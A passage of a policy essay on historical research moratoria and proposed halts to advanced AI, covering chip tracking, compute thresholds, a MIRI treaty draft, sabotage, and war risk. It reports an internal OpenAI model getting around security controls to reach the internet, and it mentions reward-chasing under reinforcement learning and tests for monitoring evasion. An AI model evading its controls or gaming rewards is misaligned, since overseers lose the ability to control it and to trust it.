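The call has nevertheless gained official support. Nearly 100 experts signed a statement in February 2025 opposing the creation of mirror life unless future work convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a global moratorium. The US policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous research, which makes it ineligible for federal funding.

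For now the halt is easy to keep, since nobody can build a mirror organism and few people would want one. But in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to build one was growing and that more groups might eventually try, BBC Science Focus reports. Deciding how far research may go is harder, because individual mirror molecules could be useful in medicine, but some of the work on them also brings a complete organism closer. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) suggests starting with voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action.

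### What made some halts hold

The table compares the halts on five features. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Halt | Military or commercial value | Visibility of violations | Capable actors | Clear line | Condition for ending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Low at the time | Medium, since scientists publish | A small field | Fairly clear | A review of the hazards | Held, then gave way to rules |
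| All nuclear tests, 1958 | High | Low for small underground tests | Three countries, then four | Clear | One year, then a treaty | Collapsed after 34 months |
| Nuclear tests except underground, 1963 | High, but with a substitute | High | A few countries | Clear | None | Held among the countries that joined |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Military | Low | Many countries | Depends on purpose | None | The Soviet Union broke it in secret |
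| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Low | Medium, through grant reviews | Many laboratories | Disputed | A new policy | Held for funded work, with exceptions |
| Heritable editing, since 2018 | Low, perhaps rising | Low | Many laboratories | Clear | Disputed | National bans, no global agreement |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Low | Unknown | None yet | Clear only for a whole organism | Convincing evidence of safety | Too early to judge |

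The nuclear test halts of 1958 and 1963 make the most useful comparison because the same three governments made both, and the weapons were just as valuable each time. The second halt was much easier to verify and still allowed underground tests. Its looser limits help explain both why it lasted and why it did so little to slow the arms race. Relations between the governments had also improved by 1963, so the treaty's design may not be the only reason it lasted.

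Agreements were easier to negotiate when few actors had the technology, but they could still collapse. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing had only three members, and one of them ended it. With heritable genome editing, a single scientist could act against the wishes of nearly everyone in the field.

It also helps to specify what would end a moratorium, because people will give up more if they know what would let them start again. The recombinant DNA halt led to a conference within seven months. The two American halts on gain-of-function research were supposed to end with new policies, but each policy took more than three times as long as planned, so a pause that lasts until new rules are ready is likely to be long.

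### Stopped, or simply not wanted

Many technologies disappear without any agreement to stop them. In 1961 President Kennedy canceled a program to build nuclear-powered aircraft after 15 years and about $1 billion, because a useful one was still a long way off. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, stopped flying in 2003 mainly because it was expensive to run, although a US ban on supersonic flight over land had also limited its market. Neither case shows that governments can stop a technology people badly want.

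What happens when a restriction ends can show whether it was holding back work that people wanted to do. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, it tested 31 weapons in three months. When the gain-of-function pause ended in 2017, a leading flu researcher said that his team would now propose the experiments it had been unable to do. Both restrictions had clearly held back work that people wanted to do. This test can't yet be applied to heritable editing or mirror life, where much of the restraint may come from a lack of need.

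### What the record implies for AI

Useful technologies can sometimes be stopped. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, at the height of an arms race, and never resumed them. But these moratoria restricted particular experiments, weapons or uses, usually while related work continued. None erased the knowledge of how to do what it banned, and none stopped a general technology that was already making large profits, so the claim that technology cannot be stopped is more plausible for technologies of that kind.

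The success of past moratoria is also not enough to show that AI can be stopped. AI has military and commercial value, and the same research often underlies both dangerous and useful systems. In those respects, it is a harder case than recombinant DNA in 1974 or mirror life today. It is more like nuclear testing, with a few leading developers in rival countries, although an advance in software is not a distinct event like a nuclear explosion.

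Seven halts are too few to estimate a success rate, and they are not a representative sample, because people remember dramatic successes and failures and forget proposals that nobody adopted. The cases suggest that a halt limited to the most powerful AI systems, with ordinary uses still allowed, would have a better chance than a halt on all AI research. The limited halt could still fail as the 1963 treaty did, if developers found another route to the same dangerous abilities.

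## How a halt to advanced AI would be enforced, and what it does to the risk of war

Since 2023, scientists, legislators and AI companies have proposed halts ranging from a six-month pause to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Most would still allow ordinary uses of AI, but few explain how violations would be detected or what would happen to violators. Those details largely determine whether a halt would make great-power war more or less likely.

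### What the proposals would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. Its signers asked them to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

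The institute's October 2025 statement asked for more. Its signers, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Those conditions may never be met.

US legislators have since turned both ideas into bills. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the letter and the statement and summarizes a March 2026 bill that would stop the construction of new AI data centers. Existing ones would keep running, so companies could keep training better models in them.

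*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

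The definition of superintelligence could cause problems. In the sponsors' summary, it includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. In their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI has to exceed human performance in most domains. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet the first definition. The second is harder to meet, but a company would still need to know whether a model would be legal before training it.

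Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI down without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess their most advanced models for risks, submit them to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

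Amodei's remaining principle is a speed limit. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a government agency required it, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps of its own. It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of data, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), small-scale research continues during the delay, and the company may use a model in the waiting period for safety and security work.

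A few hours after Amodei published his plan on November 30, OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and require companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Business Standard reports that the pause came after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

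| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if companies failed to act |
| Statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific agreement on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| Data center bill, March 2026 | Building new AI data centers | Congress passes an AI safety law | US government |
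| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Never | A new federal agency |
| | Other advanced AI development | The agency's rules and reviews are ready | The same agency |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Using a new model to build better ones | 60 to 90 days, or longer | US government |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Crossing a capability threshold | Safeguards are sufficient | Shared standards among companies |

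OpenAI's plan is the vaguest about enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan doesn't say where the first limit would be set or who would check compliance, and that it sets no penalty.

### Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are very large, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

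Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a reason not to pause alone, but a weak reason to reject a pause that China joins. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Mowshowitz suspects he would not, and finds no explanation in Amodei's essay for his confidence that AI can be built safely.

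Even a worldwide pause would delay the benefits of advanced AI, and people would die waiting for them. How much this should count against a pause depends largely on how dangerous AI is now and how much safer extra time would make it.

Amodei has given a rough answer to the second question. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his September essay, in which he wrote that "an extra year or two" of safety research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His own measures would probably buy much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the delays with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group:

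- A 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.
- A 14-day wait would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout.
- The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

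These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the model depends on many guesses about how AI speeds up research. Even so, if Amodei is right that safety needs an extra year or two, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days looks too short.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is not far enough ahead of China to slow down alone for that long without losing its lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

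Other critics doubt that the companies will keep their word. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have done none of what the essay describes. Before OpenAI's September pause, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had complained that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had done little to back up their promises to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards.

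### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Governments that agreed to a halt would have the same problem, with more at stake. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that AI companies might slow down or pause together, under an arrangement loosely modeled on agreements on intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American reports that Anthropic thought this would work only if all the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

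The United States and the Soviet Union could count missiles and watch each other destroy them. Nobody can count AI models that way, because a model is a file that anyone can copy. Most plans for verifying a halt therefore start with AI chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make.

Inspectors could record each advanced chip as it left the factory and follow it through sale, resale and scrapping. Chips already in use would be harder to track, because inspectors would have to match old sales records against what they found in data centers. Some of this tracking may begin for other reasons. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Congress is considering closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, mainly to keep them out of China.

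The count would have to be very accurate. The size of a training run is:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 50,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. If a country had five million such chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 50,000 would be enough for that run.

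The next step is to find the large data centers. Owners would declare theirs, and other countries would look for undeclared ones. With cooling and other equipment, 50,000 chips use about 70 megawatts, more than 50,000 American homes use. Satellites can spot the power lines and cooling units such a site needs. A violator could split the chips among 50 sites, each using no more power than a modest factory, but training across distant sites is slower and more complicated.

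Finally, inspectors must work out what the declared chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an old one. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional records of a model's state during training. Inspectors could take the records from a random sample of chips, rerun parts of the declared work, and check whether the results match the records.

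Random checks could be quite effective. Suppose a company secretly uses 1% of its chips for a banned training run. If inspectors check 300 of the company's chips at random, the chance that they find at least one used for the run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This assumes that the company can't forge the records or hide the chips.

Modern training is harder to inspect because it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. The chips spend much of their time producing answers, as they would for ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using those answers to change the model.

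Inspectors would also need access to highly valuable secrets. Mowshowitz writes that companies that promised evaluators the same access as employees have not fully provided it, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Chinese inspectors in an American military data center would meet far more resistance than these friendly evaluators. The best verification methods would therefore let inspectors confirm that a country is obeying the limits without seeing its models.

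### Why a fixed compute threshold wears out

Many proposed laws define advanced AI by the number of operations used to train it, called "training compute". Companies can estimate this before training starts, and inspectors can check it against the number of chips. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a US Senate bill, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, though officials could propose a new definition.

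By the end of 2026, a law using that threshold would have missed many of the models it was presumably meant to cover. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so they need less compute to reach the same ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed after t years is the original amount divided by g^t. The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train and assumes efficiency triples every year. The last two columns give the chips and power needed to train an equally capable model in 58 days.

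| Years later | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 50,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5,600 | 8 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 620 | 0.9 megawatts |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 69 | 0.1 megawatts |

The tripling is only an illustration. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, 620 chips would be enough after about two and a half years. Either way, a training run that once needed a huge data center soon fits into an ordinary building, where inspectors would struggle to find it. To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency improves.

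In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 as one test of which developers its regulatory framework would cover. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wanted to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute with a measure of what models can do.

OpenAI prefers a measure based on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity falls when a model has more compute or uses it better, so the measure would capture some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the measure useful but points out that it covers only pretraining and is hard to compare across companies.

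Kaplan showed why that matters. The table uses pretraining prediction error, which is closely related to perplexity, and an index of overall ability. Lower error and higher index scores are better.

| OpenAI model | Prediction error in pretraining | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. OpenAI had improved o1 and o3 through reinforcement learning, which hardly affects this measure. Kaplan warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers to rely even more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways nobody intended. He would combine ability tests with outside auditors, a waiting period and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

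Direct tests of ability have a different weakness. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model might become. Regulators who judged each model separately could therefore approve dangerous ones. Tests also come late, because a model must exist before anyone can test it. A compute limit is much cruder, but governments can apply it before training starts, which makes it more suitable for a treaty between countries that do not trust each other.

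### The treaty drafted at MIRI

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. In November 2025, MIRI's Aaron Scher and three colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of more dangerous AI but lets people keep using existing systems.

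The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 Senate bill. It allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 if developers declare them and accept monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 on further training of existing models at least partly addresses the problem of reinforcement learning.

Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations and 18 days to perform 10^22. Small developers could therefore still do some undeclared training, but nobody could train a banned model quickly without many more chips.

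The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the ban harder to verify, because better algorithms could otherwise weaken these limits. This restriction is essential but very hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a few researchers could make an important discovery and leave little evidence. The draft relies partly on whistleblowers and on tracking the relevant experts, which would seriously intrude on the lives of people who had done nothing wrong.

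Scher and his colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that further progress could weaken it. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 operations at the end of 2026 can do what a run of 3 × 10^24 could do when they published the plan. They also accepted that governments lacked the will to sign such an agreement.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

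President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He may have meant AI in general. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he had ordered officials to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and was apparently unaware that the word has a specific meaning. Either way, he clearly rejected a slowdown.

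The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. An executive order in June set up a process for companies to share advanced models with the government before releasing them, and Trump has since announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies, favors embedded evaluators.

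In September the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victories in November made safety laws more likely, but Trump could still veto them.

China has not backed a halt either. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the state-run Global Times accused him of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper's reaction is not a negotiating position, and Beijing does support international cooperation on AI in general. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but did not suggest stopping development.

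Amodei's plan gives China some reason for suspicion. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety but also tighten controls on chip exports, and he supports an 18-month ban on selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. Export controls could lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer pause, but they could also persuade Chinese leaders that any proposed halt is meant to lock in that lead.

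The two governments have agreed on one measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help them clear up a false alarm, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building AI.

### Enforcement by force and sabotage

In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the open letter calling for a six-month pause asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, a ceiling on compute that would fall as algorithms improved, and tracking of every AI chip sold. He wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. He meant action by states to enforce an international agreement, not violence by individuals.

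The argument depends on how dangerous the data center is. Suppose an air strike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill five billion people. The strike's expected death toll is then 500 million. It would save lives on balance only if the AI project otherwise had more than about a 6% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today.

Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would accept the strike even if the project were much less likely to cause it. If such a war had a 2% chance of killing everyone, the strike would carry a 0.2% risk of extinction, so a project with a 1% risk would be the greater danger. Both calculations assume that the strike ends the project. If the builders have another data center, the strike may only delay them, and the case for bombing is much weaker.

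The MIRI draft also lets members respond to serious violations with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage to force. The threat of force might be credible against a small country without nuclear weapons. But neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centers without risking the war that a halt is supposed to help prevent.

Sabotage could restrain AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that a great power would act to stop any rival from gaining overwhelming AI. It would spy on the rival's projects, corrupt their training runs and attack their power supply, and would bomb data centers only if these measures failed. The paper argues that the threat of such attacks would discourage everyone from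 trying to build overwhelming AI. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

One weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that sabotage has to come before a rival's AI becomes decisive, when outsiders can only guess how close it is, whereas nuclear retaliation is threatened in response to an unmistakable attack. Each side must also know roughly what would provoke sabotage, and no government has said what would.

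Sabotage may also have to be repeated constantly, since developers keep copies of their models and can repair their equipment. If each operation delayed a project by three months, a state would need four a year to keep it stalled. If each had a 2% chance of starting a war, the yearly risk would be 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8%, nearly four times the historical rate for great-power war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat alone will usually be enough, and they suggest building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

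### How a halt changes the risk of war

If two rival governments both trusted a halt, neither would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, which is one motive for a preventive attack. Both would also have less reason to rush untested AI into their armed forces.

Much of this benefit disappears if they do not trust the halt. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and intelligence agencies detect 80% of cheating but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years in which the rival is honest. The chance of an alarm in a given year is then 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 13.5%. A government that bombed a data center after every alarm would attack an innocent country about 70% of the time.

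If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, there would be far fewer alarms, and 81% of them would be right. Inspections would therefore help clear countries that are complying as well as catch those that are cheating. The Sanders and Casar bill makes international agreements a goal of US policy, but a US law could not give inspectors access to China.

A halt also creates a danger that arms control experts call breakout. If a country stopped training but kept a million chips running for ordinary customers, it could switch them to a banned project and complete 10^26 operations in about three days. A run ten times larger would take a month. Inspectors who visited every three months would discover the violation too late, so the other side might attack at the first sign of one.

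If chips kept improving during the halt, the hardware overhang would make breakout more tempting every year. Continuous monitoring would give a cheat less time. A treaty that removed or destroyed chips would make breakout slower, but it would also take away much of the computing power people use for medicine, science and business.

Whether a halt raises the overall risk of war depends heavily on how governments respond to accusations of cheating. Suppose one country seriously accuses another in 20% of years, 10% of accusations lead to a strike, and 30% of strikes lead to a great-power war. The halt then adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.6 percentage points, to the yearly chance of war. In the earlier example of a one-year delay, using Ord's figures, the added risk would have to be about 1.5 percentage points to cancel the benefit of the halt. With the other figures unchanged, that would happen only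 if at least a quarter of accusations led to strikes.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the wars that a halt would prevent. If the AI race adds one percentage point a year to the chance of war, ending it would more than offset the 0.6 points. A halt could therefore make war less likely if it had good inspections and a slow, agreed response to suspected violations, but it could easily make war more likely if it relied on spying and immediate air strikes.

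If only one country halted AI development, its rival would have no inspections to resent or agreement to break, but might pull ahead. The country that had stopped might then attack to avoid falling behind, or restart development in a hurry. Lifland's plan for the United States to pause first carries this risk, which is why he would resume development if negotiations failed.

### How a war could end a halt, or impose one

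A halt would probably not survive a war between its main members. Governments at war expel inspectors, hide their military projects and look for any advantage over the enemy. Even without any fighting, the Berlin crisis was enough to end the nuclear test moratorium in 1961. If war ended a halt on advanced AI, development would resume just when a government might accept almost any risk of an accident to avoid defeat.

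A war over Taiwan could also stop AI development, without any agreement, by destroying the factories that make most advanced chips. But the chips already in use would keep working, and better algorithms could get more out of them. If chips last six years on average, as assumed earlier, about 85% of them would survive each year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, the effective computing power available for training would still grow about 2.5 times a year.

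Efficiency would probably improve more slowly than that, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Effective computing power would shrink only if efficiency improved by less than about 18% a year. Losing the chip factories might therefore slow AI considerably without stopping it, unless the war also destroyed the data centers or their electricity supply.

A halt caused by war would give people little of the time that a moratorium is meant to provide. Safety researchers would lose their chips too, and armed forces would have first claim on any that remained. Governments that survived the war would rebuild their chip factories as fast as they could, with no agreement on what to do with the chips and more reason than before to fear each other.
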